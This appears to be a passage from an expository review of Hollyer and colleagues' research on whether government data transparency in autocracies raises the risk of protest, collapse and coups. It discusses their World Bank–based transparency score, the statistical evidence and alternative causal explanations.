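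In this model, the reward for protesting is the same whether the leader is good or bad, so a poor economic statistic matters only because it leads each citizen to expect others to protest. For the same reason, it is also an equilibrium for everyone to protest, or for nobody to, whatever the statistic shows. Hollyer and colleagues set these equilibria aside as unrealistic and worse for citizens. Their prediction therefore depends on which equilibrium people play, and the coup estimates depend on there being only one.

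### Which autocracies publish, and which fall

Hollyer and colleagues measure transparency by whether governments report data to the World Bank. They record which of 240 variables in its World Development Indicators are missing for each country and year. They then use a statistical method from educational testing, which treats each variable like an exam question, to turn this record into a single yearly score for each of 125 countries from 1980 to 2010. The score does not measure how accurate the figures are, although the World Bank deletes those it finds questionable.

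They then estimate the risk that an autocratic regime falls to a revolt or gives way to democracy, given that it has lasted so far. When transparency is one standard deviation higher, this risk is 40 to 50 percent higher. The p-values range from 0.05 to 0.17, and the estimate is not significant at the 10 percent level with all control variables included. Faster growth goes with a lower risk, as the model predicts. The model also implies that growth matters more in transparent countries. The estimates have the predicted sign but are too imprecise to confirm this.

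The evidence on protest is stronger. Hollyer and colleagues compare countries with themselves over time and find more general strikes and anti-government demonstrations when transparency is higher, but no such relationship for assassinations, guerrilla warfare or coups. If transparency were linked to protest only because weak governments tend to publish more data, transparent autocracies should have more of these as well.

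### Reasons to doubt that transparency causes protest

Hollyer and colleagues say their results do not establish causation. Transparency scores vary much more between countries than within them, so a lasting difference between autocracies could explain part of the higher risk of collapse in transparent ones. State competence could also affect the results, because publishing data requires it. The researchers control for income per person and expect competent autocracies to be harder to overthrow, which would make the results understate the effect of transparency.

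Discontent is a more difficult problem. Hollyer and colleagues argue that if rulers release data to calm the public, transparency should go with less unrest, so a positive association is stronger evidence that transparency contributes to unrest. But rising discontent could lead rulers to release data as a concession and also lead to strikes, so transparency and unrest would rise together even if nobody read the statistics. Using the previous year's transparency and controlling for past unrest reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

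A government that publishes its accounts may also tolerate strikes, which would explain why transparency is associated with strikes and demonstrations but not with guerrilla warfare. The results for strikes and demonstrations hold when Hollyer and colleagues control for opposition parties in the legislature, trade openness and, in some versions, press freedom. The control for press freedom also matters because the counts of unrest come from the *New York Times*, whose reporters may see less in closed countries. With that control, an apparent link between transparency and riots disappears.

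The relationship differs in democracies. Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland (2019) argue in *Transparency, Protest and Democratic Stability* that better information makes elections more effective at removing bad leaders, and so discourages challenges to the democratic order. Any rival explanation must account for both patterns. Greater tolerance of protest might do so, since democracies already allow strikes and demonstrations.

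Transparent autocracies also seem to face a lower risk of coups. Hollyer and colleagues argue that elites hesitate to move against a leader when the public is ready to revolt, because the struggle could bring down the whole regime. If so, public information affects whether plotters attempt a coup, and a model of coups should allow for this.
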